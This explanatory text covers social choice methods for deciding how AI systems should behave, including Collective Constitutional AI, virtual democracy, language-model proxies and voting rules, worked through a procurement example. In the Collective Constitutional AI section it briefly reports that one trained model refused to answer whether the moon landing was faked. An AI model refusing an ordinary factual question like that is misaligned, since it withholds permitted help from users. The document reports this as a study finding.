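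Which objection matters most depends on whether the systems are tools or have interests of their own. If they are tools, giving votes to copies gives their owner extra votes, so the authority has good reason to refuse. But the authority needs a much better justification for the cap than convenience if the systems have interests of their own.

### Asking a sample instead of everyone

Even an agreed electorate is usually too large to question in full. A random sample of 1,000 people gives the share who would answer yes to one question to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20, whether the population is a hundred thousand or a hundred million. Choosing a whole package of answers is harder, because a designer who compares many packages may pick one that fits the sample best only by chance.

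Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how large the sample must be. Each observation pairs a randomly chosen person with a randomly chosen issue and records that person's answer, so nobody has to answer everything. Important issues come up more often. When every issue is a yes/no question, a package's score is the share of answers that it matches. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every package's score in the sample is within *ε* of its score in the whole population, provided that the number of observations *n* satisfies

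*n* ≥ (*c*/*ε*²) × *d* × (log *d* + log(1/*ε*) + log(1/*δ*))

Here *c* is a constant and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of packages is. It is the largest number of issues on which the packages cover every combination of yes and no. If an AI system has 20 yes/no settings and designers can combine them freely, *d* is 20. If they can choose only among five fixed packages, *d* is at most 2, because covering every combination on three issues would take eight packages. The sample size the formula requires then falls more than tenfold.

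The package with the best score in the sample is therefore at most 2*ε* worse than the best one available. Suppose *ε* is 3 points and the top package scores 70% in the sample. Its true score is at least 67%, and no other package's true score can exceed 73%, so the designer loses at most 6 points by choosing it.

Because the score is an average, however, a package can do well while going against the same small minority on every issue. The guarantee also requires random draws from the right population, which someone has to define beforehand. For issues with three or more options, Qiu proves impossibility results that extend Arrow's.

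### Collective Constitutional AI and its successors

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Anthropic already trained its models to follow a "constitution", a written list of principles such as choosing the less threatening of two responses. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the public wrote the list.

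The organisers recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company's tools did not track. They invited only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this screen had attracted more spam. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But far more people will have heard of ChatGPT than will have recently read about and discussed the technology. The screen removed people who pay little attention to AI, though they too may have to deal with a chatbot at a bank or a benefits office.

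Participants contributed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements, so the average person voted on at most 14% of them, much as in Qiu's model. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not do it, although it would have been among the most relevant statements for a system that checks tenders.

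Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the organisers ranked each statement by multiplying the groups' estimated rates of agreement. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The organisers chose that cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

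Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The public model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, disability and religion. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful and rated Anthropic's model slightly higher on harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while Anthropic's model refused to answer.

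On political survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. The participants may well have wanted that, since people can hold strong views and still prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics. But the study did not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

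The experiment gave the public little power. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, rate such exercises from level 0, where an organisation decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also controls when and how the public decides. They put this one at level 1, because the public informed the decision but Anthropic made it. The company used one clause from the public constitution to train a model that it released. To reach level 2, Anthropic would have needed to set in advance how it would accept or reject the public's proposals.

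*Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different approach that OpenAI took that year. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than voting on principles. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

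Concrete answers show what a principle means in practice, which the American participants had to imagine. The results also influenced the rules for OpenAI's actual products. But the company's internal review chose which changes to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The process is therefore still at level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing.

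The regional authority could improve on both exercises fairly cheaply by drawing residents at random, briefing those who know little about AI instead of screening them out, and publishing beforehand what would lead it to reject the residents' choice.

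## Finding out what people want

Once the regional authority has chosen its stakeholders, it has to measure what they want, and one person can give different answers depending on the method. For example, a procurement officer on the list ranks policy E (the independent auditor) first on a ballot. In a survey, she says that stopping corruption matters more than speed. When choosing between pairs of imaginary tenders, she consistently picks the one with the shorter delay. According to her work records, she closed 38 of her last 40 alerts without opening the file. After an auditor tells her that six of those 38 tenders were rigged, she says the system should freeze suspicious tenders (policy D).

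| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A choice or ranking among fixed options | Leaves out reasons and conditions |
| Survey | Opinions on general questions | People may not act on them, and a loaded question can change the answer |
| Pairwise comparison | Choices between two concrete cases | Takes many questions, and someone must decide which details to show |
| Observed behaviour | What people do in practice | Reflects habit and pressure as well as values |
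| Reflection | What people want after learning and thinking more | Someone must decide what they learn and when they stop |

A ballot loses a lot of information about what voters want. Picking one of five policies allows five possible answers, while ranking them allows 120. Even a full ranking can't show that the officer would accept automatic cancellation if suppliers could appeal within a day. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), Bruce Schneier calls ballots a lossy bottleneck and suggests that people could instead describe their political views in detail to an AI system.

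Asking richer questions about the same options may not be enough to find out what people want. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a study of software that assigns students to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice unless people also have more expressive ways to take part. For instance, a parent who ranks six schools cannot use the ranking to ask the city to improve the nearest one.

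### When two measurements of one person disagree

Economists have tried many times to measure people's discount rate, the percentage by which they mark down a gain for each year of waiting. At 5%, a saving of 100 euros ten years from now counts as 61 euros today. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates run from −6% to infinity. At −6%, the same saving counts as 186 euros, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of the spread comes from differences in what people were asked to value, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from differences in how the studies measured the rate. An authority deciding whether to pay for auditors now to prevent losses later could justify almost any answer by choosing which study to cite.

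Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast raises the same problem for a self-driving car, because her driving conflicts with her answers to a questionnaire. Designers could go by whichever of the two they think gives the better result, much as some states make organ donation the default and let people opt out. But then the designers have to decide whether speed or saving energy is better, which is the kind of question they hoped to leave to society.

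Which evidence is better depends on what the measurement is for. If the driver alone slows down, she loses time and does almost nothing for the climate, so she could consistently drive fast and still support a rule that slows every car. Her driving is good evidence of how she would like her own car to behave, but her answer to the questionnaire is better evidence of what she would want for the whole fleet. Similarly, the officer may have left the 38 files unopened only because she was overworked, so they are weak evidence that she wants a system nobody listens to.

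### What people would want after reflection

Some philosophers and economists would measure idealised preferences, the ones a person would have after learning the facts and thinking them through. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that this would remove the contradictions in what people currently want. The approach is appealing in the officer's case because she closed the files without knowing that six of the tenders were rigged, and it would be odd to prefer her uninformed view to her informed one.

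Baum objects that reflection can also lead people to terrible conclusions. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully from the belief that bringing someone into existence can harm but not benefit them. He concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that Benatar didn't want humanity to die out before he studied the question, so an AI system that measured Benatar's idealised view would do worse than one that measured his original view.

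One philosopher's case is weak evidence about reflection in general, and Baum accepts that nobody knows how common such cases are. Benatar would also deny that his view got worse. Baum needs an ethical standard of his own to say that it did, and he raised this same difficulty for people who trust the wisdom of crowds. But a designer who prefers idealised views also needs a standard, so neither choice is neutral.

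The designer must also specify how people reflect, including whether they do it together or alone. Yudkowsky wanted people's views to develop together because he expected this to make people nicer. Baum replies that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Someone also has to decide how long the process runs and what to do with any contradictions that remain.

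These choices seem much less worrying when the person reflects for herself. The authority can show the officer the auditor's findings, let her question the auditor, and ask her again a week later. She can reject the exercise or keep her old opinion. If a machine simulates her reflection, she may not recognise the result, and nobody can check it without having her go through the actual process.

Some of those with standing can't say what they want. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they have to guess what the results mean. Someone also has to guess what people not yet born would want, roughly as a friend casts a proxy vote for an absent member of a club. Computer scientists have applied a similar idea to people who could answer but don't have time to do so in every case.

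### Virtual democracy, step by step

A public body may handle thousands of alerts a year, far too many for a vote on each. Virtual democracy replaces those votes with predictions. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, describe the method, which would work like this for the authority:

1. Collect comparisons. Each stakeholder sees pairs of possible responses to an alert and picks one from each pair, perhaps several dozen times.
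2. Fit a model for each person. Software describes every response by its features, such as days of delay, and finds the weights that best explain that person's choices.
3. Predict rankings in a new case. When an alert arrives, each person's model scores the available responses and ranks them.
4. Combine the predicted rankings with a voting rule.

The usual model adds up weighted features. If option *x* has features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, its score for a given person is *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …, where the *β*s are that person's weights. People don't always choose the option with the higher score, so the model allows for chance:

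probability of choosing *x* over *z* = Φ(score of *x* − score of *z*)

The function Φ, which comes from the bell curve, turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. Suppose a stakeholder's weights add one point for every 20 extra rigged tenders caught and subtract one point for every 16 days of delay. She compares two policies, one of which catches 20 more rigged tenders but takes eight days longer. That policy scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points more, so the model predicts a probability of Φ(0.5), or about 69%, that she would choose it. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make her recorded choices most probable.

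### Cars, kidneys and food

The largest attempt used the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom it should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to fit a model for each person. The models had 23 features, including whether people were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many doctors, children or dogs were involved. Running 1.3 million models would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers averaged everyone's weights into a single summary model.

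The summary model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures measure how well the averaged model reproduced the individual models' collective choice, not how often the system agreed with real people, because the researchers didn't know how the 1.3 million people would have voted on the test cases.

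The individual models probably contained larger errors. People had made about 14 comparisons on average, fewer than the 23 weights in each person's model. In a simulation with 20 artificial voters and ten features, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 did so 92.4% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the error to cancel out across so many people. They also cited later work that improved predictions by assuming that people's weights are similar. They intended the system only for cases where technical and legal rules did not settle what the car should do.

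In a kidney exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most patients a kidney. Several sets often tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used public opinion to break those ties.

In a first survey, 100 people said which facts about a patient should and should not matter. Age came up most often, but the question had given it as an example. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other illness (none or skin cancer in remission). Each person judged all 28 pairs, which made 8,092 choices. People chose the 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness in 94% of that patient's comparisons, and the 70-year-old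 heavy drinker with skin cancer in 6.4%.

Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of scores for the whole group. If two patients have scores *p* and *q*, the model predicts that a random participant picks the first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*). The favourite patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission scored 0.236, so the model predicts that participants pick the favourite over the other patient 1/1.236 = 81% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues warned that such a score doesn't measure how much good a transplant does. Nearly everyone might prefer one patient to another, but only slightly.

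In simulations of five years of matching, the algorithm found kidneys for about 62% of patients with or without the scores. But with the scores, the most favoured type of patient received a kidney nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of this effect was on patients whose blood types made them hard to match. Replacing the scores with nearly equal ones that kept the same ranking made very little difference. This addresses much of the warning, as long as the scores are only used to break ties. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their numbers in a real exchange, because the participants were online workers who had no medical advice.

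The third project worked with people its result would affect. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project to build a virtual democracy with staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Of the 23 participants, 15 finished.

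Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, described by eight factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Many then wrote explicit scoring rules, and 13 answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided that size shouldn't matter, and checked whether she could apply this consistently. Her revised preference is a modest kind of idealised preference that she reached through her own reflection.

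The researchers tested both models on 50 new comparisons per person. The individual results in *WeBuildAI* range from 56% to 94% for the learned models, where guessing would score about 50%. Averaging them by role gives the following:

| Role | People tested | Learned model | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 2 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
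| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |

The groups are tiny, but the table shows how an overall average of 83% can hide weaker predictions for one role. Letting people choose between their models could reduce the problem. If every volunteer had used the more accurate of their two models, the volunteers' average would have been 86%. But one recipient chose his handwritten rules, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

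The finished system ranked the recipients for each donation with the Borda count and showed the top twelve to a staff member, who made the decision. On past donations, it spread food more fairly than the staff had, without making trips longer. Lee and colleagues also report that participants trusted the system and thought it was fair. The pantries' clients had no models, and the researchers relied on the pantries' staff to speak for them.

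Later work has mostly tried to fix weaknesses in these designs. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging people's weights affects minorities. Suppose 70% of people care only about one feature and 30% care only about another. If every kind of dispute between the two groups is equally likely, the averaged model gives the minority's preferred answer in about 26% of disputes. If the groups' priorities conflict more sharply, with weights 150 degrees apart instead of 90, that share falls to about 13%. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) keeps a separate model for each country in the Moral Machine data and applies voting rules to the models' predictions over 100 rounds of decisions.

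*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies preference elicitation to policies for transplanting donated hearts. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about who should receive a kidney. Some changed their minds or lacked confidence in their choices, which a model with fixed weights doesn't capture.

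### Proxies built on language models

The models above work only on options that someone has reduced to a list of features. A language model can read a proposal in ordinary words, so an AI proxy built on one can predict how a person would vote on almost anything. Developers can put the person's past answers and opinions into the prompt, or fine-tune the model by training it further on such data.

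In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett and colleagues (2023) set a useful standard: a proxy represents someone well if putting it in that person's place leaves the group's outcome the same. They fine-tuned models to stand in for people in a consensus-finding exercise and concluded that the approach was feasible. The Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements, similarly relies on predicting how each member would rank the drafts.

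Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose AI proxies for people who own shares through investment funds. Fund managers usually vote on their behalf but know little about what they want. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. Under the proposal, each investor would answer questions about their views, and a proxy would estimate the probability that they support each motion. The fund would weight these probabilities by how much each investor has invested.

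Suppose three investors hold 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and their proxies estimate the probability that each supports a motion at 40%, 90% and 70%. Weighted by holdings, the estimated support is 0.55 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 58.5%. Fulay and colleagues would also allow rounding each probability to a yes or no first. Then only the two smaller investors count as supporters, so support drops to 45% and the motion fails. Someone has to choose between these methods before seeing the result.

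Tests of how accurately such proxies predict individuals' answers have had mixed results. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted their answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that, across 19 studies, the correlation between people's answers and their proxies' answers was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

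Part of the gap may come from the measures. If 90 of 100 people answer yes, a model that predicts yes for everyone is 90% accurate and misses all ten dissenters. Correlation measures whether a model's predictions track the differences between people, which matters more if the purpose is to represent each of them.

Accuracy also differs between groups. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence that language models predict majority groups better than minorities and sometimes caricature the people they simulate, though giving the models detailed personal information reduces the bias. Peng and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A fund that relied on such proxies could represent its wealthier investors more accurately than its poorer ones, even before it weighted votes by money.

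*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports a more promising result for the group as a whole. The study used language models to predict individual choices about policy proposals from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models were more accurate than assuming that everyone backs whatever their preferred side proposes. Adding their predictions to a random sample of real answers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. But Peng and colleagues found that detailed personal data did little to improve predictions of a group's average answer. The Brazilian result supports using predictions to supplement real answers rather than replace them.

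Fulay and colleagues hope that proxies will eventually predict how investors would vote with more time and knowledge. Proxies would then again be predicting idealised preferences, which are hard to check. A fund can compare an ordinary prediction with a real vote, but investors never cast the better-informed vote. The closest test would be to brief a random group of investors thoroughly and compare their votes with the predictions. Fulay and colleagues also worry that investors with proxies might stop paying attention to the companies they own, in which case fewer of them would notice a proxy's mistakes.

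### How an accurate model can name the wrong winner

Suppose that, of 100 people choosing between A and B, 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B. A model predicts A's supporters correctly 80% of the time and B's supporters 95% of the time.

| | Predicted for A | Predicted for B |
|---|---|---|
| 55 people who prefer A | 44 | 11 |
| 45 people who prefer B | 2.25 | 42.75 |
| Total | 46.25 | 53.75 |

The model is right about 44 + 42.75 = 86.75 people out of 100, yet it predicts a comfortable win for B because it counts 11 of A's votes as B's and only 2.25 of B's votes as A's.

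If the model had been 86.75% accurate for both groups, A would have received 55 × 0.8675 + 45 × 0.1325 = 53.7 predicted votes and won. On average, equal error rates shrink the winner's lead but don't reverse it. Kahng and colleagues studied roughly this situation and proved that if every voter's predicted ranking contains the same level of random error, the Borda count is very unlikely to reverse the order of two options with clearly different scores, and that the risk falls quickly as the number of voters grows. They also constructed a case in which rules that follow head-to-head majorities would probably reverse the order of two options despite clear margins. The proof doesn't cover a model that predicts some voters' preferences more accurately than others'. With two options, the Borda count just counts votes, so it also picks B in the original example, where accuracy differed between the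 groups.

This kind of error gets worse as the group grows. With 100 people and independent errors, A would still come out ahead by chance about one time in ten. With 10,000 people split the same way, the model would put B ahead almost every time.

The authority can correct the result if it knows both error rates. Let *s* be A's true share. A's predicted share is 0.80*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), and setting this equal to 0.4625 gives *s* = 0.4125/0.75 = 55%. But the authority has to estimate the error rates from people whose real votes it knows, and the rates may change with the next question.

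### Checks before using predicted votes

The authority should run these checks before it lets predictions replace anyone's vote:

- Is prediction necessary? Asking 55 people to choose among five policies once is cheap, and real answers are better. Prediction makes more sense for the thousands of alerts that follow.
- Does the model work on new questions? The authority should hold back some of each person's answers, test the model on them, and publish the range as well as the average. A stakeholder whose model scores 56% is barely represented.
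- Does it beat a simple guess? One comparison is a model that predicts the majority's answer for everyone. Another is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again a few weeks later, since there is little point in expecting a model to do much better.
- Do the errors lean one way? Testers should collect real votes from a random sample and calculate accuracy separately for supporters of each option, and for groups such as suppliers and residents. The sample must be large enough. Checking 50 supporters of A would pin down an accuracy of 80% only to within about 11 percentage points.
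- Is the predicted margin larger than the likely error? If it isn't, the authority should hold a real vote.
- Can people inspect and overrule their proxy? Each stakeholder should see how it would vote and why, correct it, and be able to vote in person or withdraw their data. Schneier warns that an AI system with such detailed knowledge of someone's politics raises serious privacy concerns.
- Are the predictions still right? Opinions change, and so do the cases. The authority could put a random selection of alerts to a real vote every few months and stop using the proxies for any kind of case where the two results diverge.

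## Choosing the rule that combines the views

The regional authority has now asked its 55 stakeholders to rank the five policies for a suspicious tender: cancel it automatically (A), send the procurement officer a private note (B), publish a warning (C), freeze it until the head of the authority clears it (D) or pass the file to an independent auditor (E). The ballots contain only six different rankings:

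| Number of people | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 18 | A, D, E, C, B |
| 12 | B, E, D, C, A |
| 10 | C, B, E, D, A |
| 9 | D, C, E, B, A |
| 4 | E, B, D, C, A |
| 2 | E, C, D, B, A |

Five common voting rules pick five different winners from these ballots. Teachers have used elections like this for decades. In *Who Should Win This Election*, Malkevitch (1999) gave students 55 ballots on five choices, then asked whether they were still happy with plurality. *Voting and Elections*, an American Mathematical Society column, applies five rules to an election with 55 voters and gets a different winner each time.

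### Five rules and five winners

Plurality elects A with 18 first places, against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E. The rule is simple, since people only have to name a favourite. A has the largest group of committed supporters, but the other 37 stakeholders all rank A last.

A runoff between the top two, A and B, avoids that result, and B wins it by 37 to 18. This rule can never elect an option that loses every head-to-head vote, because the winner must win the runoff, which is itself a head-to-head vote. But B beats only A, and would lose to C, D and E.

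Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, moves those ballots to their next choice, and repeats this until one option has a majority:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Round 2 | 18 | 16 | 12 | 9 | out |
| Round 3 | 18 | 16 | 21 | out | out |
| Round 4 | 18 | out | 37 | out | out |

C wins. People can safely support an unpopular favourite in the first round, because their ballots still count after it is eliminated. The drawback is that a ballot's lower rankings count only once the options above them are eliminated, so E goes out first even though all 55 stakeholders rank it in their top three.

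The head-to-head votes determine both the Borda count and the Condorcet winner. Each row below shows how many stakeholders prefer one policy to each of the others.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Over E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
| E | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

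The total is the policy's Borda count, and D wins with 136 points to E's 134. Borda uses every place on every ballot and favors options that most people find fairly good. But D leads only because it does better than E against C. If the authority withdrew C, which neither side expects to win, E would beat D by 98 to 93. Three of E's supporters could also reverse the result by ranking D one place lower than they honestly would.

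E is the Condorcet winner, although it beats D by a single vote. If the authority chooses anything else, a majority would rather have E. This approach needs a backup because a cycle leaves no winner. AMS describes two. Duncan Black's method uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner. Edward Nanson's method repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda count and recounts. It always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one.

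The five winners make the stakeholders look more divided than they are. A, B and C all lose to both D and E, so the real choice is between D and E. If one more person preferred D to E, D would win under both Borda and Condorcet. The case for E is slightly stronger because nobody ranks it below third, while ten people rank D fourth. Every rule is open to some objection, as the next section shows, but Black's method would be a sensible choice here if the authority committed to it before seeing the ballots.

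### Groups and repeat voters

The authority must also decide whether to count people one by one or in groups. Baum gives the example of US presidential elections, in which Al Gore in 2000 and Hillary Clinton in 2016 won more votes than their opponents but lost in the electoral college. If the authority divides its 55 stakeholders into five panels of 11 and gives each panel one vote, D can beat E by three panels to two if D's 27 supporters are split evenly among three panels. Even 18 supporters would be enough if six sat in each of those panels.

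Counting by group can also protect minorities. The US Senate gives every state two seats so that large states cannot always outvote small ones. A separate panel for suppliers might be reasonable for the same reason, as long as suppliers don't draw the boundaries between groups.

Systems that learn from use often count interactions rather than people. Baum notes that the users who sent the most messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay had the most influence on it, and that giving each person an equal say might have worked better. A procurement system that learned from every dismissal would similarly give the most weight to the officers who dismiss the most alerts.

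### How strongly people care

E beats D by 28 to 27, but the rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one to the other. Suppose that, on some common scale, the 28 would each lose 1 point of satisfaction if the authority chose D, and the 27 would each lose 4 if it chose E. The total loss would be 28 points under D and 108 under E. Yudkowsky had this kind of case in mind when he suggested that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

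Adding up stakeholders' scores requires a common scale, which is difficult to establish. If one stakeholder multiplies all her scores by ten, she still makes the same choices but has ten times as much influence on the total. The authority could rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, but that would treat a supplier who might go bankrupt and a resident who barely cares as having equally much at stake. It could instead ask about consequences it can check, such as expected losses in euros or days, though a euro also matters more to some people than to others.

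Some people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything else. Baum imagines one person who thinks excessive pollution should never be allowed and another who thinks nobody should ever be told how to drive. A system that measures the strength of their views could assign them infinite values with opposite signs, and the sum would be undefined. The designer can cap the strength of any view, but this misrepresents people who sincerely believe no trade is acceptable.

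It helps to check whether protected values conflict before weighing them. One stakeholder may insist that no machine should ever punish a company, and another that no suspicious tender should ever go ahead unexamined. Policy A violates the first value and policy B can violate the second, but policy E respects both because a human auditor examines the file and decides.

### Total welfare and the worst-off

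Even with perfectly comparable scores, the authority would have to decide what to do with them. Here are invented scores for three equally large groups:

| | Auditors | Residents | Suppliers | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| Policy E | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 180 | 5 |

Maximising total welfare favours D, since the auditors and residents gain more than the suppliers lose. Protecting the worst-off favours E. Maximising the total allows severe harm to a few people if enough others benefit slightly. Looking only at the lowest score would permit a large loss for everyone else to raise the suppliers from 1 to 2.

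The product, known as Nash welfare, is a compromise. It falls sharply when any score is close to zero, but still rises when people who are already well off gain. It also reduces the problem of scale, because multiplying one group's scores by ten multiplies every policy's product by ten and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. The choice of zero still matters, so someone has to decide what counts as no benefit.

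Total welfare seems a reasonable starting point for a safeguard against corruption, with a minimum level of protection for companies that the system might wrongly accuse.

### Decisions that recur

The authority chooses among the five policies once, but its system may then rank thousands of alerts by urgency. A small disadvantage to the same minority in each decision could add up over years.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, designed a fixed scoring rule to prevent this. Each person has a set of weights for an alert's features, such as contract size and strength of evidence, and the authority needs one collective set. The aim is proportionality, meaning that if a share *α* of people have the same weights, the collective ranking should agree with theirs on at least a share *α* of all pairs of alerts in the long run.

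It helps to picture each set of weights as an arrow. Doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the arrow's direction matters. If alerts are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose arrows are *φ* degrees apart disagree on a share *φ*/180 of pairs. Instead of the ordinary average of the weights, Baharav and colleagues use the angular mean, the direction that minimises

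*α*₁*φ*₁² + *α*₂*φ*₂² + … + *α*ₙ*φ*ₙ²

where *φ*₁ is the angle between the collective arrow and the first group's arrow, and so on.

When groups of 70% and 30% have arrows 150 degrees apart, the ordinary average gives the minority its way in only about 13% of disputes, as the previous section showed. The angular mean lies 45 degrees from the majority's arrow and 105 degrees from the minority's, so it matches the minority's view in 45/150 = 30% of disputes, exactly the minority's share of the population. Across all pairs, including those on which the groups agree, the resulting collective ranking matches the minority's on 42% and the majority's on 75%.

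Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean meets the proportionality target for any number of groups, provided that alerts are spread evenly. The guarantee is modest because it counts pairs that the groups already agree on. A group of 30% that agrees with everyone else on 40% of pairs could lose every dispute and still get its proportional share. Baharav and colleagues also prove that no fixed scoring rule can guarantee proportionality within each batch of alerts. For example, a batch of two alerts contains only one comparison, so if the groups disagree on it, one side gets nothing. The shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

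In data from the Moral Machine, a kidney allocation survey and the food charity in Pittsburgh, people's weights were so similar that every rule tested was proportional. On subsets selected for more disagreement, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average. A rule that adjusts to each batch did even better, but its weights aren't fixed, so officials would find it harder to explain why one alert came first.

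Proportionality makes most sense when people have different interests or tastes, and less when they disagree about facts. If 30% of stakeholders wrongly believe that a certain type of contract is never rigged, following them in 30% of disputes would just produce more mistakes.

### Deciding which options are acceptable at all

An institution may want to decide which behaviours of an AI system to permit and choose among them later. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) call this collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. Each person ranks the options and marks which ones are acceptable. The group can then reject an option if too few people accept it, if it harms a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better option exists.

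Suppose each of the 55 stakeholders accepts only their top three policies. All 55 then accept E, 45 accept D, 26 accept B, 21 accept C and 18 accept A. If the authority requires a majority, only D and E remain.

Under the minority test, a group that makes up a share *s* of the voters can block an option if none of its members accepts it and they all prefer more than a share 1 − *s* of the options to it. The 18 people who rank B last are 33% of the stakeholders, so they need to prefer more than 67% of the policies to B. They prefer four out of five, or 80%, so they can block B by themselves. No group can block D. The ten people who reject it would have to prefer more than 82% of the policies to it, and they prefer only 60%.

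The third reason rules out D, because everyone accepts E and ten people reject D. The authority would therefore consent only to E, which is also the Condorcet winner.

Dong and colleagues recommend a version of the minority test that divides a group's size by the number of people who accept the option, rather than by the number of voters. Under this version, small groups keep roughly their proportional power, and no option can pass if a majority rejects it. They tried several rules on 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any of them as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority rule approved a response that failed the original minority test. In 52 cases, the original minority test alone approved a response with less than majority support. The recommended version avoided both problems.

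This approach suits rules about what an AI system may never do, where avoiding serious objections matters more than finding a favourite. But a minority's power to block a policy depends on the list of options. If the authority added a sixth policy that the 18 dislike even more than B, they would prefer only four of the six policies to B, or 66.7%, just short of the 67.3% they need to block it alone. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer honestly.

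### The voting rule inside a reward model

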